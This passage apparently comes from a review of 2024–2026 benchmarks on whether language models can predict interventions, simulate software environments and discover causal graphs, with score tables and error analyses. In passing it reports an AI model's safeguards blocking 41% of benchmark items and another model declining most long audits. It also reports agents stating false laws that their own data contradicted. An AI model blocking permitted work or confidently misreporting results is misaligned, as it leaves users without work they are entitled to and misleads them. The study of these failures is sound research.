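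Both reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek R1 and Nemotron Ultra, got every game right. The paper appeared in May 2026, but most of the models it covers date from 2024 or 2025, so this version of the test is probably too easy for current models.

The column for normal rules shows how many errors come from miscounting. Gemma 2 got 19% of ordinary games wrong, so its errors in the altered games can't all come from applying the usual rules of football. In games where misses score, a model that always applied the usual rules would be right only when the game was a draw, which happens about a quarter of the time.

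Adding three correctly worked examples to the prompt lowered the average accuracy over all models and rules from 95% to 82%. DeepSeek R1 dropped from 100% to 88% when misses scored, and Gemma 2 dropped from 48% to 7%. Gemma 2 would have got about 25% by ignoring the new rule, so ignoring it can't fully explain the 7%. Albright and colleagues suspect that the models weren't used to the format of the examples, but they didn't test this.

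The researchers measured certainty in six models from OpenAI and Google using entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all the probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over several. Wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones. A developer with access to the probabilities could therefore have spotted some errors, though a person reading the answers might have seen no sign of doubt. The paper adds that higher entropy doesn't show a bias towards real-world rules, since a model that lost count could also have high entropy.

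### Descriptions that leave gaps

Real descriptions of systems seldom list every causal link. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 4,145 passages, mostly from news and encyclopedia articles, with three multiple-choice questions. One is about a cause or effect in the passage, one about a new intervention, and one about what would have happened if the past had been different. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and answers, and human annotators edited them. The researchers kept only cause-effect pairs that three strong models failed to recognise as causal without the passage, so models are less likely to answer from memory.

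The scores below, in percent, are for models that saw no worked examples. The human figures come from five students who answered questions on 100 of the passages.

| | Cause or effect in the passage | New intervention |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87 | 53 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64 | 31 |

Large models nearly matched people at finding a cause in the text but were about eleven points behind on questions about interventions. Small models were much further behind on interventions. Qwen3 4B, for example, was almost as good as GPT-4o at finding causes but 25 points worse on interventions.

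The questions may explain part of the gap. In one passage, on medieval Cyprus, new Catholic prelates seize the income of the Greek Orthodox bishops. The question is what will happen if the Pope orders the prelates to share some of it. According to the answer key, the prelates will use the payments to press the bishops into accepting their authority. One of the wrong options is that the local population will revolt in support of the bishops. Neither answer follows strictly from the passage, and choosing between them takes a sense of what is plausible as well as an understanding of causes. Still, the students agreed with the key 93% of the time, so the questions can't be mostly arbitrary.

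Each question had four wrong options, one of each type, so a model that guessed would choose each type in 25% of its errors. Of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on interventions, 46% were unfounded statements, which add something not stated or implied in the passage. Another 21% were true but irrelevant statements, 18% contradicted the passage, and 15% reversed cause and effect. On questions about a cause or effect in the passage, irrelevant statements were the most common error. Gemini 3 Pro's errors on interventions were more evenly spread, with about 35% unfounded and 36% irrelevant.

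The unfounded answers resemble confident hallucinations, but Li and colleagues measured only the models' errors, not their confidence, because the models had to choose one of five options and couldn't express doubt.

### Larger systems written as programs

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) shows what happens as a fully described system grows, which the tests above do not. It writes each structural causal model as a short Python program with one function per variable, starting with one variable and adding others one at a time, up to ten. In the main version, the variables have meaningless names such as "belu" and "mevu". When a background input is set to "n", for example, one rule makes mevu "Y" if belu is true and "N" if it is false. Setting belu to false, written do(belu = false), then makes mevu "N".

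The model sees the whole program and the background values, and has to give the value of every variable after the intervention. A single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Random guessing therefore succeeds less often than the 50% expected on a yes-or-no question, and almost never for a large system.

These are the percentages of intervention questions that each model got right on its first answer, averaged over systems of one to ten variables:

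| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training on simulators | 35 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 16 | 19 |

The two columns use different programs as well as different names, so the names alone may not explain the gap. GPT-5.5's 45% is surprisingly low for a model of its generation, since following a ten-function program is fairly routine. The researchers didn't control how much computation each model used to answer, and more computation might have raised GPT-5.5's score considerably.

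Accuracy falls sharply as systems get larger. In a separate set of runs, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B got 90% of intervention questions right for systems of one variable, 23% for five and 5% for ten. The decline is about what one would expect if the model were no worse at any single step in a large system but had more steps to get wrong. A model that got each variable right 74% of the time, independently of the others, would score 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% on five variables and 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5% on ten. In reality, the errors aren't independent, because one mistake will often cause others further down the chain.

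The project's main purpose was training. The small Qwen model attempted questions about systems of two variables, then four, six and eight. The researchers ran the program to check each answer and trained the model further on its own correct solutions. This order worked better than using the same number of questions about only the smallest or only the largest systems. The model's score on interventions in new systems with meaningless names rose from 16% to 35%.

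Some of the improvement carried over to new material. On medical systems described in English, training only on code with meaningless names raised the model's average score on intervention questions from 14% to 29%. Training on English descriptions with meaningless names raised it only to 18%. The gain from training on code can't come from memorised medical facts, and it is harder to attribute to quirks of wording than the gain Clarke's team got by training on CLadder. But Astorga and colleagues caution that better answers don't guarantee that a model has learned causal mechanisms that hold in every setting.

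In the tests with complete descriptions, a model does well by following the stated rules and keeping track of their consequences. The best models could do this for small systems by 2024, and the remaining errors have more to do with length, wording and false-sounding premises than with the idea of an intervention. But the prompt's writer has already chosen the variables, decided which ones affect which, and ruled out hidden causes. If a prompt leaves out the pump and states that the lamp raises the pressure, a model that follows the prompt will apply the do-operator correctly and predict 74% after someone switches on the lamp, but that prediction will be wrong for the real machine.

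## Software and text environments

Software is a good place to test prediction from a complete description, because a program's code contains every rule the program follows, while an English description of a machine can leave out parts. The language model reads an action such as "mark task T-002 as completed", which is an intervention on the program's stored data, and predicts what the program would return and how the data would change. Running the real program gives the correct answer. Developers also train AI agents in software environments, which are expensive to build, and a language model that could imitate the software would save much of that cost.

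### When the model can read the code

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 cases from 167 small systems. Each prompt contained all the stored data before an action, the action and the code that carries it out. The model had to write the program's reply and list every addition, change and deletion in the data.

Each case has two scores. Feedback match requires the reply to be identical to the real one. Config match applies the model's list of changes to the old data and requires the result to be identical to the real new data, so one wrong value out of seven counts as a complete failure.

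In 100 of the cases, the action fails or only looks something up, so the data stay the same and the correct answer is an empty list of changes. All seven models scored at least 99% on config match in these cases, but doing so takes little skill. A program that always returned an empty list would score 25% on the whole test, and the models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%.

The other 300 cases, in which the data do change, are more informative. These are the percentages each model got right:

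| Model | Reply | New data | New data, with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 64 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 23 | 24 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5 | 82 | 21 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69 | 10 | 19 |

(Claude and MiniMax have low scores for replies largely because they often left out the structured wrapper around the message.)

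The first two columns of figures come from non-thinking mode, in which a model answers without writing out long working first. When Liu and colleagues turned reasoning on, only DeepSeek improved much, even though writing out the steps should make code much easier to trace.

Accuracy fell steeply as actions changed more of the data. The models got 36% to 72% of cases right with one change, 8% to 28% with two, and at most 4% with five. The kind of change also mattered. GPT-5.4 got 2% of the five-change cases right but 44% of the seven-change ones. The large cases that models solved mostly repeat one simple change, such as blocking a run of consecutive dates in a calendar, whereas a typical five-change case updates several unrelated fields.

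Some cases were impossible to predict because the program stored a value that the prompt didn't include, such as the current time. Of GPT-5.4's 202 failures on cases with three or more changes, 28% involved a clock reading or a similar value. Excluding those cases would raise its score in the table from 23% to only about 28%, so most of the failures have another cause.

A common error was to predict the main effect of an action but miss its side effects. When the program also created a new record, such as a log entry, 68% to 79% of the failed answers for larger cases left it out. Models also replaced the code's rules with ordinary expectations. In a case about returning borrowed equipment, four models gave the equipment the same plausible status, which doesn't appear in the code.

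Sometimes the models invented a rule. In one case, someone submits three wildlife observations and the program accepts them. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted a rejection, with errors such as "Invalid latitude: 38.75", although that latitude is valid. DeepSeek predicted that the program would reject the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. In another case, the action requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek's predicted output also included a complete analysis of Sony's. These answers look like hallucinations, even though the prompt contained everything needed to avoid them. They also sound confident, but the answer format gave the models no way to express doubt, and the researchers didn't measure confidence.

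Such errors can be hard to notice. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong predictions on cases with three or more changes came with a correct reply. In those cases, an agent practising in the simulator would see the right message while the underlying data were wrong.

### When the model has only the history

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) sets a harder task. The model sees a record of earlier actions and replies, then a final action, and must write the next reply. The record contains all the necessary facts and rules, but not the current data, which the model may have to reconstruct from hundreds of earlier steps. The 1,632 items cover code, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. The researchers wrote the rules themselves for 955 of the items, so those systems are unlikely to be in training data.

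The benchmark tests four capabilities a simulator needs: keeping the state consistent with the history, giving each action its real effects, matching the system's format, and enforcing its limits. It divides these into 19 narrower skills, such as remembering a value from many steps ago, counting usage against a quota, and undoing a batch of changes when one of them fails. Each item tests one skill.

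A program grades the answers where it can, by comparing values, structure and error types with the real reply. If the comparison is inconclusive, for instance because a model described a game's outcome in different words, GPT-5.6 Terra judges the answer without being told which model wrote it. Terra agreed with the researchers' provisional verdicts on 79% of 130 borderline answers, so its individual verdicts on close calls are not very reliable.

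The team tested 18 general-purpose models, at high reasoning settings, and two specialised simulators. GPT-6 Astra solved the most items (49.6%), ahead of Grok 4.6 (28.1%), Claude Opus 5.5 (26.4%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (25.3%). All twenty systems failed the same 631 items. Claude's score is hard to compare with the others because Anthropic's safeguards, mostly those against cyberattacks, blocked 41% of the items, which the team counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 45% of the remaining items, but those may have been easier. Neither this study nor *EnvSimBench* measured how well people do.

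Saban and colleagues emphasise that success averaged only 5% when an action also changed things it didn't name, but the details don't support the conclusion that models can't follow the indirect effects of an intervention. The table gives average success over all 20 models in percent, with the number of items in brackets. The last column covers only the items for which the team ran the action and checked what it changed.

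| What the action changes | All items | Checked items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 (552) | 43 (552) |
| One thing it names | 27 (33) | 49 (18) |
| Several things it names | 28 (59) | 37 (44) |
| Things it doesn't name | 5 (977) | 52 (24) |

Almost all the items behind the 5% are long audits, which the team put in the last row because of how it had built them. In an audit, the model must give many values after a long history, and a single mistake fails the whole answer. In one, GPT-5.5 got 88 fields right but gave an account balance as −95 instead of −94, which also made the total wrong. The effect of history length is also hard to separate from how the items were built. Success fell from 42% to 11% when the deciding event was more than 40 steps back, but the gap disappeared among items from the same generator.

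Models sometimes predict that an action will succeed when it fails. In one game, earlier turns had used up a crafting quota. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted the reply "Crafted one charge for banana (2/2)", but the game returned "banana is full; crafting quota exceeded". The prediction is plausible from the last action alone, but it ignores a limit from eleven steps earlier. Thirteen of the twenty models got this item right. The opposite mistake, inventing a rejection as in the latitude example, was rare. Models predicted an error for only 1.2% of the actions that succeeded.

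In the audits, a model could apply the rules correctly to a wrong value. One business system approves requests partly on the basis of a resource's status, which depends on two numbers called its capability and its revision. The status is number

(capability + revision) mod 4

in the list provisioned, active, suspended, retired, counting from zero, where "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. The capability is set or changed 49 times over 720 steps, and the system never displays it. Its final value was 89 and the revision was 60, so the remainder was 1 and the resource was active. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and approved the request. Grok 4.6 reported a capability of 262, a value the resource had never had. That gives a remainder of 2, so Grok correctly concluded from its wrong number that the resource was suspended, and denied the request. Astra passed 56 of the 76 audits of this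 kind, and no other model passed more than three.

GPT-6 Sol declined to answer on 285 of 357 long audits, in one case writing that it couldn't "reliably compute the exact counterfactual audit". The answers could in principle be found, since Astra found many of them by working much longer. Declining is still more useful than inventing a number, because the user at least knows not to rely on the result, but the benchmark scores both as zero.

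### A simulator trained on one game

Models can score far higher when they have been trained on the system they are predicting. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks in which a player types commands to move around and handle objects. Seven commercial models predicted the game's next reply exactly 35% to 65% of the time, or 57% to 77% when the prompt contained three examples. Two small models reached 99.9% and 99.7% after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of data) on records of 40,000 games.

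Some of the gain probably came from learning the game's stock phrases, since three examples were enough to raise GPT-5's score from 35% to 67%. But the scores don't show that the models can predict how a new system behaves, mainly because the same rules produced the training and test games. The 40,000 training games included many examples of what the ordinary commands do, so ALFWorld was no longer an unseen system for the models.

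However, they had learned more than particular rooms. When the team changed the layout or introduced new types of room, agents succeeded about as often inside the simulator as in the real game. This generalisation is useful, but a new room changes only where things are at the start, and opening a drawer still reveals what is in it. Like the altered penalty shootouts in football, a test of prediction in a new system would have to change the rules, for instance by making a microwave cool food.

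Training helps much less with systems outside the training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 6,230 examples from systems outside their test. The model got about 27% of the state-changing cases right, compared with 23% for the best of the large models. Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers trained as a simulator for seven kinds of environment, scored 14.5% on GlobeBench, though nobody has tested the same model there without that training.

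Even within one environment, how well a simulator works depends on whose actions it was trained on. For a second game, about science experiments, Li and colleagues trained a simulator only on games played by GPT-4o. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini planned its actions in this simulator, its plans succeeded in the real game 6% of the time, compared with 13% when it played the real game directly. Training the simulator on games by four different players raised the success rate of the plans from 6% to 10%. These numbers are small, but there is a plausible explanation: a weak player tries actions that a strong one never does, so the strong player's games don't include the results of those actions.

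### What past orders leave out

A simulator can also make wrong predictions about actions that appear thousands of times in the records. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027; released October 2026) uses payments and shipments as an example. The shop below, with invented numbers, shows how the problem arises.

A clerk reviews each order and decides whether to charge the customer's card at once. The clerk knows what is on the shelves, but the log records only orders, payments and shipments. Out of 1,000 orders, the item is in stock for 600. The clerk charges 540 of these at once, along with 60 of the 400 orders whose item is out of stock. An order ships the next day only if the item is in stock and the customer has paid. In the log, then, 540 of the 600 charged orders ship the next day:

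P(ships | charged) = 540 / 600 = 0.90

A simulator that has learned the log perfectly will therefore predict 90%. Now the shop gives the clerk's job to an AI agent, which charges every card at once. All 1,000 customers pay, but the warehouse still has only 600 of the items:

P(ships | do(charged)) = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

The stock level is the confounder. Nothing ships without payment, so payment does affect shipping, but the effect looks larger in the log than it is.

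Song and Cai prove that the mean squared error of such a simulator under intervention is at least the squared gap between the two answers, here 0.3² = 0.09, however long the log is. In this shop the error would be 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a simulator that answered 60%. The mistake also carries over to later steps. If everyone who paid but received nothing asks for a refund, the simulator will predict 100 refunds, but the shop will have to pay 400. In other systems, later steps may shrink or cancel the error.

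The problem disappears if the simulator's input includes the stock level. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) shows that, for models that forecast time series, the predicted effect is the true effect plus a confounding term, which is zero if the model's inputs block every path through a common cause. In the shop, charging a card appears to raise the chance of shipment by 90 percentage points but actually raises it by 60, so the confounding term is 30 points.

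This condition limits how widely the argument applies. In ALFWorld, the simulator had the text GPT-4o used to choose its commands, plus a full description of the starting state, so nothing hidden could affect both the command and its result. Logs of human work are less likely to meet the condition, because people often act on things they don't write down.

Song and Cai propose a remedy, CausalCompose, which searches records for actions in one part of a system that are repeatedly followed by a response in another, then builds a causal graph from these links. They report that it improves planning, most clearly for agents that use software tools. But the method treats recorded actions as interventions, which is safe only if nothing hidden influenced the choice of action. From the clerk's log, it could correctly learn that payment leads to shipment and still wrongly predict that 90% of orders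 would ship. The shop could find the right figure by charging a random sample of cards regardless of stock and counting how many of those orders ship.

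## Simulated laboratories with hidden laws

The shop in the last section could find the true effect of charging a card only by experimenting. A language model can also experiment in a simulated laboratory, where a program generates new laws for each test and runs the experiments the model specifies. Because the laws are recorded in the program, researchers can check both the model's predictions and its explanation of how the system works.

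Yang, Zhang and colleagues built such a laboratory around invented crystals in *CausaLab* (May 2026). Each crystal has a few properties, such as radiation, temperature and pressure, and a resonance frequency. For each episode, a program draws a random structural causal model with three to seven variables, including the frequency. The agent is a language model in a harness that keeps its notes and operates the laboratory. The agent is given the names of the properties and the general form of the equations (usually linear), but not the causal graph or any of the numbers.

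The agent first reads old records of other crystals. It can then adjust the properties of a test crystal, one at a time, and see the results. Finally, it has to give the frequency of another crystal in a reactor, whose other properties are visible. All the crystals in an episode obey the same equations but have different starting values.

### One episode

Here is a small system of this kind, with invented numbers:

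- radiation = a starting value
- temperature = a starting value + 2 × radiation
- frequency = 50 + 3 × temperature + 4 × radiation

The agent sees only these readings:

| Crystal | Radiation | Temperature | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record 1 | 10 | 40 | 210 |
| Old record 2 | 15 | 60 | 290 |
| Test crystal, before any experiment | 10 | 30 | 180 |
| Reactor crystal | 30 | 80 | ? |

It can work out the answer without an experiment. Record 1 and the test crystal have the same radiation, but their temperatures differ by 10 and their frequencies by 30, so each degree adds 3 to the frequency. From record 1 to record 2, the temperature rises by 20, which accounts for 60 points of the 80-point rise in frequency. The other 20 points must come from the 5 extra units of radiation, so each unit adds 4. That leaves a constant of 50, so the reactor crystal's frequency is 50 + 240 + 120 = 410.

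Suppose someone turns the reactor crystal's radiation down from 30 to 20. If the temperature stays at 80, the frequency falls to 370. If radiation drives temperature, the temperature falls to 60 and the frequency to 310. The three complete readings aren't enough to tell which will happen, so an agent can pass CausaLab's test and still be unable to predict the effect of this intervention.

Two experiments on the test crystal show that radiation affects temperature but not the reverse. When the agent raises the radiation from 10 to 20, the temperature rises from 30 to 50 and the frequency from 180 to 280. When it then enters a temperature of 20, the display shows a temperature of 60 and a frequency of 310, with the radiation still at 20.

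The temperature reads 60 after the agent enters 20 because CausaLab's controls make soft interventions, which replace only a variable's starting value and leave its causes in place (20 + 2 × 20 = 60). A hard intervention, do(temperature = 20), would hold the temperature at 20. Soft interventions help the agent because the difference between the value it enters and the value it reads is exactly the effect of the temperature's causes. For a variable with no causes, such as radiation here, soft and hard interventions give the same result.

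### Correct predictions from incomplete laws

Yang and colleagues score the predicted frequency and the reported graph separately. The graph score is again F1, calculated from precision (the share of reported arrows that are right) and recall (the share of true arrows reported):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, an agent that reports only the two arrows into frequency makes no false claims but misses one of the three arrows, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8.

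The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting on systems of six variables, which have about nine arrows on average.

| Evidence | Correct frequency | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records and up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Up to 20 experiments | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

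Yang and colleagues rightly conclude from the first row that a correct prediction is not enough to show that a model has found the mechanism. But GPT-5.2's 0.47 reflects omissions rather than belief in a false mechanism. Every arrow it reported was correct, and it found all the arrows into frequency. It left out the arrows among the other properties, which are hard to establish from 20 records and which the task doesn't require. The instructions had also asked agents without experiments to be explicit about what remained ambiguous. The omission would matter only for predicting the effect of an intervention, such as turning down the reactor crystal's radiation.

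When GPT-5.2 ran its own experiments, it found more than twice as many of the arrows, and about one in nine of those it reported was false. Its accuracy on the frequency fell by 12 points. Each setting has at most 50 systems, so the drop amounts to about six systems and may be partly due to chance. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required agents to derive the frequency equation by causal reasoning instead of fitting it to the data, which is the quickest way to a correct frequency.

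In the last row, GPT-5.2 predicted 82% of frequencies correctly, although two-thirds of the arrows it reported were apparently wrong. On four-variable systems, it got every frequency right after three experiments and no records, yet it scored only 0.34 for the equation's coefficients. It is unlikely to have calculated the right frequency every time from wrong coefficients, so its written law was probably missing or out of date in many of these runs. The graph score measures only what an agent writes down, which may differ from what it used to make its predictions.

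Accuracy can also fall much more than F1. When the researchers added squared terms to the equations of four-variable systems, GPT-5-mini's accuracy halved, from 48% to 24%, while its F1 for the graph fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. It still identified roughly which variables affected which, but got the numbers wrong. A hidden disturbance that shifted several variables at once after each experiment, much like a confounder, instead lowered F1 to between 0.61 and 0.70. Accuracy stayed between 40% and 54% unless the disturbance was set to act on the frequency itself.

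GPT-5-mini also predicted much better when it was given the results of well-chosen experiments instead of choosing its own. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 90% with four variables and from 24% to 44% with six, but its graph scores fell slightly, by about 0.06 each time. The better data helped it fit the frequency equation but not work out the rest of the system.

In the main tests, agents received two records and could run four experiments per property. Larger systems were harder for every model, even though they came with more experiments:

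| Variables | GPT-5.2 high: correct / F1 | GPT-5-mini: correct / F1 | Qwen3.5 with reasoning: correct / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% / 1.00 | 90% / 0.89 | 96% / 0.80 |
| 4 | 94% / 0.96 | 48% / 0.79 | 52% / 0.60 |
| 5 | 92% / 0.91 | 18% / 0.70 | 36% / 0.58 |
| 6 | 80% / 0.84 | 24% / 0.63 | 34% / 0.48 |
| 7 | 64% / 0.75 | 16% / 0.52 | 36% / 0.39 |

On seven-variable systems, Qwen3.5 correctly predicted the frequency more than twice as often as GPT-5-mini but produced a worse graph. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. The study reports no scores for people or a statistical program, so it is hard to say how difficult a seven-variable system is.

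*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) similarly separates prediction from explanation, using simulated particles that move under a hidden force law. It gives an agent one score for predicting new trajectories and another for how well its explanation agrees with a human-written rubric.

### Stopping before checking

On systems of four and five variables, GPT-5-mini typically gave its final answer with about half of its experiments unused. It did this in both successful and failed runs, so stopping early can't fully explain the failures. In the example above, two experiments are enough. The failed runs differed from the successful ones in that their final laws contradicted data the agent had already collected.

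Suppose that an agent raises the radiation from 10 to 20, sees the frequency go from 180 to 280, and concludes that

frequency = 80 + 10 × radiation

This fits both readings. But old record 1 has a radiation of 10 and a frequency of 210, whereas the law gives a frequency of 180. An agent that doesn't look back at the record will answer 380 for the reactor crystal instead of 410.

Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checked its law against all its data before answering. On four-variable systems, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 48% to 60%. That is a good improvement for little extra work, though it amounts to about six more systems out of 50. GPT-5.2 got 94% on systems of this size without the extra step.

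The researchers describe the failure as overconfidence, which they inferred from the agents' behaviour without asking how sure the agents were. The harness also contributed, since its instructions required a complete equation, with a number for every coefficient, before an agent could use the reactor. An agent couldn't express uncertainty in that equation. Even so, in the failed runs the agents stated false laws as fact when their own notes contained the evidence against those laws.

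### Laws that have to run

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, May 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can predict the effects of interventions. The prompt contains 8 to 11 tables of data, most of them recorded under a different hard intervention, and the model doesn't choose any experiments. Each system has six to ten variables, which are either 0 or 1. Three of them get their values from outside the system, and each of the others follows a logical formula that the model has to work out and write down. A program then runs the model's formulas under eight interventions the model hasn't seen.

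For example, suppose a light has two switches. In the data, it is off when both are down, on when both are up, and off when only the second is up. Two formulas fit: the light follows the first switch, or it comes on only when both are up. They predict different results when someone puts the first switch up and the second down. The scoring accepts any formula that gives the right values, however it is written.

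A set of formulas must reproduce every value in the supplied tables and under all eight new interventions to pass the strict test. The percentages below come from 250 systems with the order of the variables (a list in which causes come before their effects) hidden and 250 with it revealed.

| System | Fits supplied data, order hidden | Passes strict test, order hidden | Passes strict test, order revealed |
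|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 29 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 16 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Program that searches for formulas | 90 | 54 | 60 |
| Program that estimates the graph, then fits formulas | 99.6 | 62 | 60 |

Both search programs fit the supplied data on at least 90% of the systems but failed the strict test on around 40%. The data must therefore often be consistent with several laws, as with the two switches, so a score near 100% is unrealistic. The strict test also understates how well GPT-5.4 did, because a single error fails a system. GPT-5.4 scored only 29%, but on average its formulas gave entirely correct results for about 70% of the new interventions.

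GPT-5.4 also gave answers that contradicted data in the prompt 37% of the time, which is harder to excuse. Batzoglou made another version with extra tables that ruled out every alternative law his searches had found. In that version, every model answer that fitted the supplied data also passed all the new interventions. The remaining difficulty was finding formulas that fitted the data. A few lines of code would have detected the formulas that didn't fit, a failure similar to the one in CausaLab.

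However, the language models had no tools, so they couldn't run code. Most ran at medium reasoning effort, and they had to produce the formulas directly, while the search programs could test large numbers of candidates. The comparison is a fair measure of what a language model can do unaided, but it provides little evidence about an agent that can write its own search program.

Small mistakes in the graph greatly hurt performance. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.89 for the arrows but got the whole graph exactly right in only 28% of systems. When the whole graph was right, its formulas passed the strict test 77% of the time. In CausaLab, by contrast, 92% of answers were correct despite a graph score of 0.47, because those answers depended on only one equation.

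Models did much better when Batzoglou gave them a law that fitted the data and asked them to find a different law that also fitted, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 succeeded 84% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 95%, although Gemini had found a fitting law by itself for only 11% of the same systems. Models given one explanation can therefore often devise an experiment that would test it against another.

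### Choosing what to test

The newest evidence on choosing experiments is more favourable to the best models. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An agent must find which variables directly affect an outcome, and by how much, using a budget for observations and hard interventions. The variables have random names and the measurements are noisy.

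One intervention may set several variables at once, which helps the agent avoid mistaking indirect effects for direct ones. In the crystal example, an extra unit of radiation raises the frequency by 10, but only 4 of that is direct. The other 2 × 3 = 6 comes through the temperature. To measure the direct effect, the agent must hold the temperature fixed while it changes the radiation, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment.

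In one test, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of direct causes in all 15 systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93% of them, and the two weakest models did so in 33% and 13%. Strong models differed from weak ones in whether they ran controlled experiments. In a group of six models, two ran about ten per episode and the other four ran at most one.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors in linear systems to the design of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. As evidence, they report how Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed when given ready-made data. It found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the data came from controlled experiments, and in 9 of 15 when the data came from uncontrolled ones.

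But the 94% figure leaves out the plain observations that agents had also collected. Every variable in these systems is visible, so a standard regression can find the direct causes from observations alone. A scripted regression did so in 296 of 300 trials, using a fifth of the agents' default budget. When the researchers counted what a regression on the agents' own observations would have shown, the share of errors due to missing or weak evidence fell from 94% to 31%. In 65% of the errors, the agent had enough evidence but drew no answer from it. Poor analysis therefore seems to be at least as large a problem as poor experiments, though most of the errors came from one model, Sonnet 4.6.

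Increasing the budget 125-fold raised success from 17% to 78%, but four basic statistical tools did better on the smallest budget. Limiting how much data an agent could obtain at once raised success from 21% to 64%, partly because agents ran more controlled experiments. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so when given a written five-step procedure. They then found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems, still fewer than GPT-6 Astra found without help.

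Agents can also state causal directions that their data don't support. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) gave two models small, noisy data sets from systems of four to seven variables, plus a few hard interventions. The agents had to submit the whole graph but could leave a link undirected if they were unsure. The baseline combined a simple rule for choosing interventions with PC, a classical algorithm that finds which variables are connected and then directs the links it can.

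| Method | Reported arrows that were right | True arrows found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with a rule for interventions | 67% | 33% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 30% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 19% | 0.23 |
| Random graphs | 35% | 25% | 0.24 |

The arrows from both models were about as reliable as arrows drawn at random. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better without any interventions (F1 of 0.36), and Deb and colleagues suggest that on some systems it changed correct directions after seeing experimental data. They used only 48 systems and describe their results as a calibration of the benchmark, so the exact scores matter less than the overall pattern, which is that PC made few claims, most of them correct, while the models made more than the evidence supported.

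A different prompt produced the opposite behaviour. It gave the models only correlations, warned that correlation doesn't imply causation, and asked them to leave out directions they weren't sure of. Both models then left out every direction. Neither behaviour is well calibrated, and the wording of the prompt probably had a large effect on which one appeared.

### Whether passive data limits language models in particular

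PC leaves some links without a direction because different causal graphs can imply the same pattern of correlations. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. For example, radiation might affect temperature, which affects frequency (a chain), or temperature might affect both radiation and frequency (a fork). In either system, radiation and frequency vary together, but not among crystals with the same temperature. Observations alone can't distinguish the two, but an experiment can, because changing the radiation changes the frequency only in the chain.

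This limit applies to people and statistical programs as much as to language models, but it has exceptions. If radiation and pressure are unrelated and both affect frequency, the correlations alone are enough to determine the directions of causation. The regression in Causal Discovery Bench worked because no cause was hidden and the task had already specified which variable was the outcome.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue for an additional limit, due to how language models learn. Their test, Corr2Cause, gives a model a list of which variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim follows. The argument runs as follows:

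1. In a large system, two graphs that require different answers can have almost the same description. With 24 variables, more than 99% of the text may overlap.
2. Assume that a model scores an answer by adding up fixed features of the text, with limits on the size of the features (κ) and of their weights (B).
3. If the similarity between two cases falls short of perfect by δ, their scores can differ by at most B × κ × √(2δ).
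4. As systems grow, δ approaches zero and so does the difference, so the model can no longer tell the two cases apart. More training examples don't help.

For example, with B = 10 and κ = 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 2, while a δ of 0.0002 allows only up to 0.2.

The third step is mathematically sound, but the second makes the strong assumption that training is "lazy", meaning that a network's features stay practically fixed and only their weights change. Language models learn new features in training, and a network with suitable features can respond strongly to a single word, such as "not". The theorem therefore applies only to a simplified class of predictors. It may be a fair approximation for some light fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that language models in general must fail.

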